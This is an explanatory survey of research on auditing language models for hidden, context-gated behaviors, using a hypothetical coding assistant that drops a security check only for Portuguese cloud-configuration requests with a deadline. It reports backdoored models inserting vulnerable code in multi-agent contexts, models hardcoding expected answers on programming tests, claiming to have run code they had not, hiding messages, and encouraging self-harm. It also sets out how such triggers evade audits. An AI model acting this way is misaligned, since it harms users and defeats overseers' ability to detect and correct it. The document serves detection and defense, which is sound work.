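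Several of the same researchers then looked for failures that ordinary-seeming prompts can cause, in work from the nonprofit lab Transluce. Their 2025 method, described in *3b1b Talent*, the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown's page introducing the lab, used reinforcement learning to train agents to write prompts. The training was guided by a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies match a written description. The agents' prompts sometimes led models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families to encourage self-harm.

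A lower bound of this kind is useful because the behavior may almost never appear in sampled replies, leaving the agent little to learn from. 3Blue1Brown calls these extremely sparse or even nonexistent rewards the interesting part of the problem. With a hard gate, the agent gets no reward until it meets the full trigger. Kane and colleagues add that the method needs a lot of computing power.

The group's next search, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), covered six open-weight models and used two approaches. One gradually evolved prompts toward a chosen behavior with access to the model's internals, and the other generated and tested many prompts without that access. The researchers found more than 1,300 behavior patterns and published over 175,000 transcripts. Some of the behaviors appear in 1% of replies to the prompts that elicit them, while others appear consistently.

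Another language model judged each reply using a list of yes-or-no questions. The search often exploited gaps in these lists. An early version of the self-harm test, for example, counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful. Over several rounds, people labeled transcripts, and an AI agent revised each list until the judge consistently agreed with the human labels. An auditor searching for missing security checks would face the same problem, because a loose definition would produce many false hits and the search would move toward them.

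In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when an English prompt asked about sacrificing one person in an overcrowded lifeboat. The prompt combines a moral dilemma, a request for utilitarian analysis, a comparison with another ethical theory, and labeled sections for the scenario and the task. Any one of these might be enough, or the model might need several. Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why it happens, and suggest testing which parts of a prompt matter as a next step. That is easier than finding such a prompt in the first place, and the catalog may already contain behaviors that require several features at once but whose triggers nobody has worked out.

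A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of the false claims on their own test prompts, so a smaller audit would have missed them. The other two behaviors may be absent, or the search may never have met the conditions that trigger them.

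### Searching over lists of features

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to searching for combinations of features, because it searches for categories of requests instead of individual prompts. A category is a list of properties, such as being in Chinese and asking about family roles, so each category is a candidate set of conditions.

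The researchers started with 1.4 million public user queries and had a language model list ten properties of each. They used these lists to train one model to propose realistic categories of one to four properties and another to write queries that fit a category. For each of 12 rules of conduct, such as not being sexist, a scoring model rated how badly a reply broke it.

One of the two algorithms, Query-Category Iteration, keeps the five worst exchanges it has found and asks a language model what their queries have in common. The answer becomes a new category. The algorithm then tries queries that match random subsets of the category's properties, along with some from entirely new categories, and again keeps the five worst exchanges. Trying subsets helps show which properties matter, much as removing features one at a time does. If a property doesn't matter, queries without it score just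 as badly and can replace the ones that have it.

The other algorithm trains the category-proposing model by reinforcement learning. Rahn and colleagues judged each category by the average score of 16 replies, but the training worked better when the reward was based on the worst reply. One bad reply among 15 normal ones barely changes the average, but it is the kind of clue that helps find rare behavior.

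With 102,400 queries per run, both algorithms beat random sampling in every comparison. For example, in searches for replies from GPT-4.1-Mini that threatened humanity or promoted AI supremacy, the best category from random sampling had an average score of 1.5, compared with 10.1 and 10.9 for the best categories from the two algorithms.

Some of the results resemble the coding assistant's trigger. Claude 3.5 Haiku often listed "aggressive migrants" when Russian-language queries asked for a specific number of drawbacks of Paris for tourists. These queries share a language, a topic and a format, but the behavior may not require all three. The paper's illustration of the method shows similar replies to English queries about Paris.

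The scoring model can guide these searches because it rates a mildly sexist reply worse than a neutral one. The coding assistant's replies would give it no such differences to score. If every reply contains the security check, the five rated "worst" are just the ones that the scoring model happened to misjudge, and the search will try prompts similar to theirs for no reason.

The search could still find the trigger by luck. If the queries matched the assistant's real traffic, 102,400 random ones would contain the trigger about 13 times. Query-Category Iteration draws only about 23,000 queries at random, enough for about three chance hits, because with four properties per category, only a fifth of the queries after the initial round come from new random categories. The algorithm is therefore probably worse than random sampling until its first hit, but it is much better afterward if the scoring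 model detects the missing check. If the trigger had a fifth condition as rare as the others, 102,400 random queries would have only a 3% chance of a hit.

### Auditing agents

Besides adjusting prompts, an auditing agent can form a hypothesis, choose a tool to test it, and change its approach when the test fails. AuditBench, a collection of 56 models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, measures how well agents uncover 14 hidden behaviors this way.

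Eight of the 14 descriptions limit the behavior to a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages in its output only when it believes it is generating synthetic data. None of the descriptions explicitly requires a combination of features. One model invents citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, but asking for sources is a rather trivial condition for inventing them.

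The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It did best with tools in which another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, succeeding in more than half of its runs with each of three such tools. When it had to write the inputs for the same three techniques itself, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with ordinary chat. The benefit therefore came mostly from the volume and variety of the inputs.

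That kind of variety wouldn't help much with the coding assistant. A batch of 100 ordinary requests has about a 1.2% chance of including its trigger. The tools also stop each reply after 128 tokens (words or word fragments), which may be too early to tell that a security check is missing.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the models. When they trained models on documents describing the behavior, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When they trained models on example conversations and then applied the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

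Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence when tested alone but still not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, where the model continues raw text outside the chat format, the agent never tried it.

In other runs, a tool distracted the agent. Petri, an automated tester, provided summaries of conversations it had held with the model. Agents that read the summaries sent the model only about a third as many probes of their own, and half of these agents used those probes to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped agents identify excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But agents with the summaries identified a model's concern for animals in only 37 runs, down from 60.

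Agents also failed to interpret evidence. One model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents responded by asking the model generic puzzles and coding questions, and they missed the cheating.

The sparse autoencoder helped more with a model that is skeptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder added. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Those features pointed to a single topic, whereas an agent auditing the coding assistant would need to pick out three unremarkable features from a long list and then think of trying them together.

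Human auditors have done well in at least one earlier test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, without telling them what it was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training. That tendency can affect responses to many kinds of requests, so the teams had more chances to notice it than they would have with a conjunction-gated behavior, which appears only when all the required features are present together.

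### An audit that included both contexts

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, tested an auditor on a model whose behavior does depend strictly on context. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write secure code when it works alone and vulnerable code when the prompt suggests that it is part of a system of several AI agents. They then gave it 18 new coding tasks and changed only the text that described where the request came from. The model inserted a vulnerability at these rates:

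| | Human review promised | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 0% | 0% |
| **Multiple agents** | 97% | about 100% |

This design changes one feature at a time and rules out the absence of human review as a condition for the behavior. A single-agent prompt full of multi-agent jargon also produced no vulnerabilities, so the words alone don't trigger it. An auditor wouldn't need the exact wording from training. The model was trained on nine kinds of multi-agent cues, and it inserted vulnerabilities 97.6% of the time when given five new kinds, but a version trained on only three kinds did so 18.5% of the time.

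For the audit, Wang and Mannby showed a leading AI model 36 unlabeled outputs from the backdoored model, drawn from a balanced mix of contexts. They did this ten times, then did the same with outputs from the original, clean model. Asked whether a hidden policy existed, the auditor answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model and in nine of ten on the clean one, so its answer barely helped to distinguish them. But it correctly identified the multi-agent context as the trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model, and never named that context as a trigger on the clean model.

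A named trigger is more useful than a bare "yes" because anyone can test it. An auditor who suspects multi-agent prompts can write new pairs of prompts that differ only in that respect and compare the resulting code. However, this result comes from one backdoored model and one clean model, and the behavior was almost perfectly consistent, which made the pattern easy to see.

The audit worked because the sample already contained both contexts. If all 36 outputs had come from single-agent prompts, they would almost certainly all have been secure, and any auditor would have had no difference to explain.

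The coding assistant's auditor would have to balance three features without knowing which three. A sample of 36 random prompts has about a 0.4% chance of including the trigger. If half the prompts are in Portuguese, the chance rises to about 4%. If the auditor also balances cloud configuration against other topics, nine prompts are in Portuguese and about cloud configuration, and the chance that at least one of them mentions a deadline is 37%. If half the prompts in each group also mention a deadline, four or five of the 36 contain the full trigger.

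## Can auditors combine internal states instead of prompts?

Suppose an auditor's prompts include a Portuguese request about cloud configuration and an English request for a login page with a deadline, but no prompt that combines Portuguese, cloud configuration and a deadline. The coding assistant includes its security check both times, but across the two runs the model has represented all three features internally. The auditor could take the part of the activations that represents the deadline, add it to the activations from the Portuguese request, and see what the model does.

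Combining internal states could require far fewer prompts. About 80 random prompts have a 95% chance of including each of the three conditions at least once, whereas 24,000 are needed to meet all three in the same prompt.

Research on recombining activations began with the slightly different problem of estimating how likely a model is to do something it has never done in testing.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

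Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. Given a model M, a distribution of inputs D, and a yes-or-no property C of the output, the task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is drawn from D.

Plain sampling can't estimate a probability far below one divided by the number of samples. It almost always returns zero, whether the true value is 10^-10 or 10^-20. The difference matters because a change in how people use a model can make a rare input common.

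In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the rare event is a small language model outputting a particular next token. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token, and here it always outputs the token with the highest logit.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. An input that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is its original probability. If q makes such an input 1,000 times as likely, it counts as 1/1,000 each time it is drawn.

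Wu and Hilton tested two ways to choose q. One, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each input position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the target's logit on average, then draws the helpful tokens more often. This misses interactions between tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token helps much on average, because its effect depends on its neighbor. A search for the coding assistant's trigger would undervalue a deadline for the same reason.

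Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs. It walks randomly through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and spends more time on those that give the target a high logit. Once the walk finds two tokens that work only together, it tends to keep both. But the walk fails on a hard gate, as hill climbing does.

### Turning n samples into n²

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs n random prompts instead of searching for inputs. It records the final activations, which the model's last matrix converts into logits. It then whitens these activations, transforming them so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

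Next, it splits each of the n activations into two parts. Part a lies along the direction of the shortest step from the average activation to one that outputs the target token, and part b is the rest. Adding every a to every b gives n² synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would output the target. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so a computer can sort the a's and count the successes without checking every pair.

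Suppose an output needs two independent components, one in each part, and each occurs in one prompt in 10,000. Both then occur together in one prompt in 100 million. In 65,536 prompts, each component appears about 6.6 times, but the chance of seeing both in the same prompt is only about one in 1,500. Recombination pairs every appearance of one with every appearance of the other, which gives about 6.6 × 6.6 = 43 synthetic hits among about 4.3 billion pairs. The resulting estimate is about one in 100 million, which matches the true rate.

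Recombination helps most when the two parts contribute equally to the output. In that case, QLD needs roughly p^(−1/2) samples to get a useful estimate for an output with probability p, compared with 1/p for plain sampling. If p is one in 100 million, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If one part matters twice as much as the other, Wu and Hilton calculate p^(−5/9), or about 28,000 samples. Recombination doesn't help if the output depends entirely on one part.

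They tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions of random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, English words and pieces of Python code. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each method could use about 2^16 (65,536) model calls. They measured the true probabilities using 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random samples.

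The score for each estimate was p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, where p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero. These are the averages:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would almost never produce any of the targets. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, which beat plain sampling. ITGIS was best on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to larger models having more interactions between tokens.

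QLD improved with many more samples but leveled off at a worse score than importance sampling. More samples would have fixed any error from an uneven split between the parts, so the paper concludes that the remaining error comes from treating the parts as independent.

They still see a use for methods that don't need to find a triggering input. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash would occur.

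### When uncorrelated parts aren't independent

Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b is always a². Their correlation is zero, yet recombining them would produce states with a = 0 and b = 1, which the model never enters.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that this problem mostly makes QLD's estimates too high, especially for the rarest outputs. They replaced recombination with multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps.

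An activation's score s is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the model outputs the target when s reaches zero. The method sets a series of thresholds L1, L2 and so on up to zero, and uses

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2 given s ≥ L1) × …

The method starts with 2,000 recorded activations and sets the first threshold so that about 40% pass. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies around at random without letting any fall below the threshold. Then it sets a higher threshold and repeats. Since 0.4^23 is just under 10^-9, about 23 rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion.

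The random moves follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the whitened activations. It produces extreme values more often than a bell curve would. It still treats the components as independent, but the method makes that assumption easier to change. On hexadecimal inputs, one of the hardest cases, estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the tokens tested with a bell curve, 8% with their usual distribution, and none with a distribution that allowed components to be extreme together.

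The better method depends on how rare the output is and which errors matter most. With a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting had a lower loss than QLD on the one-layer model (17.3 versus 67.3) and the four-layer model (27.6 versus 47.0), and the two nearly tied on the two-layer model. Multilevel splitting's advantage came mainly from the rarer tokens. In the two larger models, QLD did better on tokens with probabilities above about one in two million. QLD also did better overall when the loss penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to guess too high. An auditor worried about missing a catastrophe might prefer QLD for that reason.

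Importance sampling did much worse than in the original study. Its raw estimates were often zero because it found no input that produced the target output. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which reduced the resulting errors. An auditor wouldn't know the true probabilities, so the newer comparison is closer to a real audit. But unlike the other two methods, importance sampling supplies an input that produces the output when it succeeds.

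For the two-layer model, each target token took about 1.3 seconds with QLD, 72 with ITGIS, 132 with MHIS and 408 with multilevel splitting.

### Combining states before the gate

Neither study tested conjunction-gated behaviors, and both activation methods are poorly suited to them because they work on the model's final activations, after any gate has run. If the gate is hard, its output is zero in every prompt that lacks the full trigger, so recombining the outputs from those prompts also gives zero.

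With the gate ReLU(f1 + f2 + f3 − 2), the two requests to the coding assistant give the following:

| | Total inside the gate | Gate's output |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese cloud request | 0 | 0 |
| English login request with a deadline | −1 | 0 |
| Final activations combined | not recalculated | 0 |
| Earlier activations combined, then run forward | 1 | 1 |

The soft gate described earlier doesn't solve this. It outputs 0.33 when two conditions are met and 0 when only one is, so combining the final activations gives 0.33, while the real trigger gives 1. Multilevel splitting can move to activations that no prompt produced, and it might reach one that looks as if the gate had opened. But it couldn't estimate how often the gate opens, because the gate's signal never varied in the data used to fit the method.

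The auditor therefore has to combine the states before the gate and let the rest of the network run. If a sparse autoencoder represents the deadline as h3·d3, the auditor can add that term to the activations of the Portuguese request at an early layer. The auditor can also run the same prompt with and without a deadline, subtract the second set of activations from the first, and add the difference instead.

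The auditor has to intervene at a layer after the model has recognized each condition but before it combines them, and doesn't know which layer that is. In the Gaperon backdoor, for example, most of the trigger's signal was in place by layer 7, so an auditor who started at layer 10 would have been too late. The position matters too, because being in Portuguese is a property of the whole request, and changing the activations at one word may not be enough if the gate depends on several.

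Running the network forward also removes the shortcut that lets QLD use little compute. QLD's 65,536 samples form about 2.1 billion different pairs of prompts. An auditor testing 100 combined states per second would need more than eight months to run them all.

Combining states is more practical when the conditions are common. If the auditor could merge three whole prompts without losing any of their features, about 1 in 345 random sets of three would contain all the coding assistant's conditions, so testing around 1,000 merged states would often be enough. This estimate is optimistic because merging whole prompts also adds every irrelevant feature, and those may interfere with the gate.

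Adding individual features causes less interference but requires a list of features to test. At the same speed, testing every pair of 1,000 features would take 83 minutes, and testing every triple would take 19 days. The auditor would have to repeat this for each layer and starting prompt. Testing would take even longer if the model had to write complete replies, which may be the only way to notice a missing security check.

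### Experiments with combinations of features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how combinations of features affect a model's behavior. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active dictionary entries at one layer and position, removed random subsets of them, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change in behavior. They tested 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit a simple formula and the other 128 to check its predictions.

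A formula that only added up the effects of single entries ranked the subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 across three models and six behaviors. Adding a term for each pair of entries raised the average correlation to 0.996. So entries that are active in the same prompt mostly act separately on simple behaviors such as copying a word or choosing the right verb form.

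This design can't find a missing combination, because every entry comes from a single prompt. Another experiment in the paper is closer to what an auditor needs. It added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured the model's responses on 1,400 exam questions. When the formula used only the effects of single directions, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the measured responses. Including the effects of pairs raised the correlation to 0.779, but still left 39% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be fitting error, and some may come from interactions among three or more directions.

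A hard gate would stand out in such an experiment if all its conditions were among the 16 directions. When each direction is on half the time, a three-condition gate is open in one eighth of the combinations. In the best-fitting formula, single effects account for three sevenths of the variation the gate causes, pairwise interactions for another three sevenths, and the three-way interaction for the remaining seventh. A formula with only single effects and pairwise interactions would therefore capture six sevenths of the variation.

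The hard part is choosing the right 16, because a random group of 16 from a list of 1,000 contains a particular triple about once in 297,000 tries.

### Searching without a list

An auditor could instead let an optimizer choose which vector to add. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) describes a search for vectors of a fixed length that, when added at an early layer, change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The auditor doesn't need to describe the behavior to run this search.

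With a single clean arithmetic prompt, the method found backdoors planted in two versions of Qwen-1.8B. Another vector made the base version reason step by step and raised its accuracy on the arithmetic task from 11% to 63%. A variant that changes weights made the model do mathematical reasoning in Portuguese, although the search didn't target any language.

In principle, the search could find the sum d1 + d2 + d3 and open the coding assistant's gate, but it follows gradients, and the gradient through a closed ReLU gate is zero. The search also favors large changes, while the model's internal states for code with one check missing may differ very little from those for ordinary code. The search missed some subtler backdoors, which would fit this explanation but doesn't establish it.

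*Deep causal transcoding* (2024) extends this idea by approximating many layers of a model with a small network. Each unit in the network responds to one direction at the early layer and produces another at the later layer. This form suits an AND gate, because ReLU(f1 + f2 + f3 − 2) depends only on the sum of the three features. The method took about 30 seconds on one H100 to find 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model and one prompt. On a model whose developers had locked its math ability behind a password, the best vector raised accuracy from 3% to 23%, about a third of the unlocked model's accuracy.

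One version uses second derivatives, which measure whether the effect of one change depends on another. This could help an auditor screen for pairs, since a single calculation can estimate how one feature interacts with all the others. For a thousand features, a thousand calculations could replace 499,500 separate tests of pairs. But the method takes the derivatives at the unmodified activations, where the second derivatives of a closed ReLU gate are also zero.

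### Estimating without running prompts

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, including Hilton, have since tried to calculate rare behavior from a network's weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), they start with a mathematical description of the inputs and work out how each layer changes it. The description consists of cumulants, which include the averages, variances and covariances of the activations, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

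This avoids the problem with late recombination because the calculation includes the gate. If the coding assistant's three conditions are independent and each holds 5% of the time, auditors can calculate that ReLU(f1 + f2 + f3 − 2) has an average output of 0.05³, or one in 8,000, without observing all three conditions together.

In tests on random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. It continued to outperform the alternatives until events were nearly 100 times rarer.

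Language models are a much harder case than the simple networks Wu and colleagues studied, which had random weights, bell-curve inputs, and neurons that each added up many small signals. A gate that reads three on/off features is very different from those neurons. A calculation that used only the average and variance of f1 + f2 + f3 and assumed a bell curve would put the gate's average output at about 3 in 100 million, several thousand times too low. Higher-order cumulants are meant to correct such errors, but the guarantees apply only to wide random networks.

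Trained networks remain an open problem, as do networks designed to defeat the method. The researchers expect both to require information about how the weights came about, such as a training record. The developer might have that record, but an outside auditor usually wouldn't.

### States that no prompt produces

Any method that alters activations can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu call this a fundamental limitation of working with activations and recommend checking results against real inputs.

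Changing a model's internal states too strongly can break its replies. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a small test that suppressed three features two at a time. Replies to prompts about recipes and tires mostly stayed readable, but every pair broke the reply to a prompt about engines. Suppressing any one of the features twice as strongly also broke that reply, so the total size of the change may matter more than the combination. In one condition, an automated detector flagged none of the replies from Qwen3-1.7B, although only 12.5% met the test's standard for intact text.

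A damaged model may also leave out security checks, which is a serious problem for an auditor of the coding assistant. The auditor should add each feature alone, then random vectors of the same length, and measure how often the check disappears in each case. If only the full combination removes the check and the rest of the code still works, a gate is a more likely explanation than damage.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. If the auditor's "deadline" entry detects deadlines but doesn't control the behavior, like some entries that Antoun and colleagues found, adding it won't trigger the behavior even when the other two conditions are present.

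A positive result is easier to verify, because the auditor knows which features are involved. The auditor can write a few ordinary Portuguese requests about cloud configuration, give each a deadline, and read the code. If the code includes the check every time, the auditor should try other kinds of deadline before dismissing the result.

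## Does comparison with a reference model reveal the gate?

The simplest way to find differences between a suspect model and a reference model is to run both on the same prompts and compare their activations, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with triggered prompts. Without the trigger, an auditor sees mostly harmless differences, because almost any further training changes a model's activations on almost every prompt.

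Haselhorst and colleagues deal with this by first training the reference model to imitate the suspect. They call the method activation-matched finetuning.

### Copying everything except the hidden behavior

The auditor starts with a public model, ideally the one from which the suspect's developer started, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Let s_l(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l on prompt x, and r_l(x) the reference model's. Training changes the reference model's weights to minimize the average over all prompts of

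Σ ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers. The suspect stays as it is. The auditor needs no labels, no replies and no guess about the behavior.

After this training, the two models should agree on ordinary prompts, because the reference has learned to copy the harmless changes. But if the 10,000 prompts never set off the hidden behavior, nothing teaches the reference to copy the computation behind it. The missing combination that leaves a gap in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is what this method relies on. A new prompt on which the models still disagree is suspicious, and two scores measure the disagreement:

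distance score = Σ ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖

cosine score = Σ (1 − cos(r_l(x), s_l(x))).

The distance score is close to the quantity that training minimized. The cosine score compares only the directions of the activations, not their lengths, and usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly. Both scores use activations from the last position of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they don't depend on anyone noticing that a reply lacks a security check.

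### A test model with two conditions

One test model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has a political slant gated on two conditions. Its answers favor redistribution when a user both claims to work for the federal government, for example at the Department of Justice, and asks for a policy position. When only one condition holds, its answers are unremarkable.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored this model on 518 groups of ten prompts, organized by topic. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Groups related to each condition scored high by the cosine measure: +3.14 for discussions of education policy, +2.77 for questions that assume particular political views, and +3.01 for users who say they are civil rights lawyers. If the scores followed a bell curve, only one or two of the 518 groups would exceed +2.77 by chance. The researchers conclude that the score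 splits the conjunction into its two parts, although neither part reliably triggers the behavior.

An AI model rated how closely each group was related to the trigger, and twelve groups had some relevance. The whole ranking was then scored against these ratings. A ranking scores 1 if it puts the most relevant groups first, and gets less credit for a relevant group the further down it appears. Ranking by cosine score got 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 for random orders. For the top ten groups alone it got 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random orders, so an auditor who read only those ten would have found some of the relevant groups but missed many others.

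The researchers also scored new prompts with the full trigger and new near misses, for this model and seven others with backdoors:

| What sets off the behavior | Full trigger | Near misses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal job and policy question | +6.98 | +3.69 | 3.29 |
| User in emotional distress | +7.73 | +0.91 | 6.82 |
| Fixed tag | +14.93 | +6.06 | 8.87 |
| Openly racist prompt | +10.38 | +0.47 | 9.91 |
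| Secret suffix, first model | +64.64 | +8.23 | 56.41 |
| Secret suffix, second model | +95.06 | +5.94 | 89.13 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | +205.10 | +33.22 | 171.89 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | +204.26 | +3.69 | 200.57 |

The method detected the political model's conjunction, but with the lowest trigger score and the smallest gap of the eight. The number of conditions may not be the reason, because the Harry Potter trigger is in effect also a conjunction, of a topic and a tone, and it has the largest gap. Its two kinds of near miss also stood out, with +6.06 for calm prompts about Harry Potter and +2.74 for obsession with another franchise. The difference may instead come from how much the behavior changes the response. The Harry Potter model abandons the user's request and quotes Voldemort, while the political model only slants its answer, which is closer to the coding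 assistant's missing check.

The reference model also imitated the political model less well. Across the 518 groups, the average remaining difference was about 60% larger than for the other three models that the researchers trained themselves. The spread was at least twice as large, so a difference of any given size stands out less.

The near-miss score matters more than the gap for an auditor who doesn't have the trigger. The political model's near misses scored 53% as high as its full trigger, the largest share among the eight models. This looks like a soft gate, which near misses partly open without the behavior appearing in the replies.

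### Does the signal come from the gate?

It might instead come from the training data. About 5% of the political model's training examples contained the full trigger, and about another 5% were near misses with normal replies. Training on those near misses could have changed how the model processes policy questions and claims about federal jobs. The reference model was trained only on WildChat prompts, so it might lack these changes. The near misses would then stand out even in a model with no gate.

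Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether some groups score high for every suspect. They compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance ratings for all the other triggers, and most of these mismatched pairs did no better than chance. So the high scores are specific to a model, but they could still reflect its training prompts rather than its gate. Telling these apart would require a control model trained on the same prompts with a normal reply to every one.

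The choice of groups may also have helped. An AI model wrote most of them to cover ordinary requests, but the researchers themselves specified a few that were close to the triggers. They acknowledge that a large general collection of prompts would be a cleaner test. The evidence for the job condition is also weaker than it looks, because a civil rights lawyer may not work for the government and the phrase has political associations. However, the researchers also list claims of a federal position among the highest-scoring groups.

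The coding assistant poses a more basic problem because its conditions are common. Among 10,000 prompts like its usual ones, about 500 would meet each condition, about 70 would meet exactly two, and on average 1.25 would contain the full trigger. The reference model would train on all of these and could learn to copy any partial signal they produce, making near misses look normal. One or two full triggers are probably too few for it to learn the hidden computation, so the full trigger might still stand out.

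The auditor can't easily avoid this by leaving Portuguese out of the matching prompts, because every Portuguese prompt might then score high for harmless reasons. Leaving it out of the scoring prompts is no better, since the 518 groups are all in English and so could reveal at most two of the coding assistant's three conditions.

With a hard gate, the auditor would have to go back to sampling prompts at random, but the score could identify a triggered prompt among 24,000 without anyone reading the code. This assumes that the model has already processed the combination of features by the end of the prompt. The score could miss a gate that opens only when the assistant reaches the place in the code where the check belongs.

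All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single training run. The method also helps less with arbitrary passwords. For the two models with a secret suffix that makes them comply with harmful requests, the highest-ranked prompts were about topics such as weapons and cyberattacks. This revealed a change in how the models refuse, but not the suffix. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the original model's, the signal usually weakened, but the backdoor did too, and fewer than half of its triggers still worked.

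The method found a weaker signal in ordinary released models. When the researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the instruction-tuned version, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first among the 518 groups. The same procedure on Llama 2 didn't single out those topics. The researchers caution that these results tie the difference to Qwen's later training but don't show that anyone intended it.

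### From a ranking to a trigger

For a conjunction, a ranking may mainly help the auditor by shortening the list of features. The top 5% of 518 groups is 26 groups, which form 325 pairs and 2,600 triples. If those 26 groups include all the conditions, the auditor can write a prompt for every triple in far fewer tries than the 1.4 million needed to cover every triple of 1,000 features.

The scores could also guide an adaptive search. Haselhorst and colleagues propose having a language model guess the trigger, then write prompts that should score high if the guess is right and similar prompts that should not. The model would then read the suspect's replies and revise its guess. If the gate is soft, the score would give a partial signal even when the replies look normal. The researchers haven't tested this search, but they found that the score ranked the only relevant text second among 512 that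 the Harry Potter model had generated freely.

### Reading the difference in the weights

An auditor can also compare the two models' weights directly. Subtracting the original model's weights from the suspect's removes everything that further training left unchanged:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(original).

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to look for words that the model has learned to react to. For each token k, the score is the average of

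‖ΔW · x_k‖

over the matrices that first read the token in a given layer. Here x_k is the original model's representation of the token at that point. A large value means that training changed the layer's response to that token a lot.

On its own, this score is nearly useless, because training tends to strengthen the same tokens whatever it is about. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five other clean models trained from the same original:

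z(k) = (score of k − clean average for k) / clean standard deviation for k.

The method ranks tokens by their highest z in the early layers and returns the highest-ranked one with at least three letters, without running the suspect model.

The main tests used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, two small language models trained to answer questions about capital cities. After a two-word phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they agree with a wrong answer the user suggests. In all 14 models with an ordinary backdoor of this kind, the method's first choice was part of the real trigger.

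The training data also paired correct answers with decoy phrases, many of which shared one word with the trigger. The trigger therefore required two neighboring words together, and the method returned all or part of only one. Of three models with the trigger "Cobalt registry:", it returned "registry" for one and a piece of "Cobalt" for the other two. An auditor could probably guess the rest of a short phrase, but learning that the coding assistant's behavior depends on deadlines wouldn't suggest that it also depends on Portuguese.

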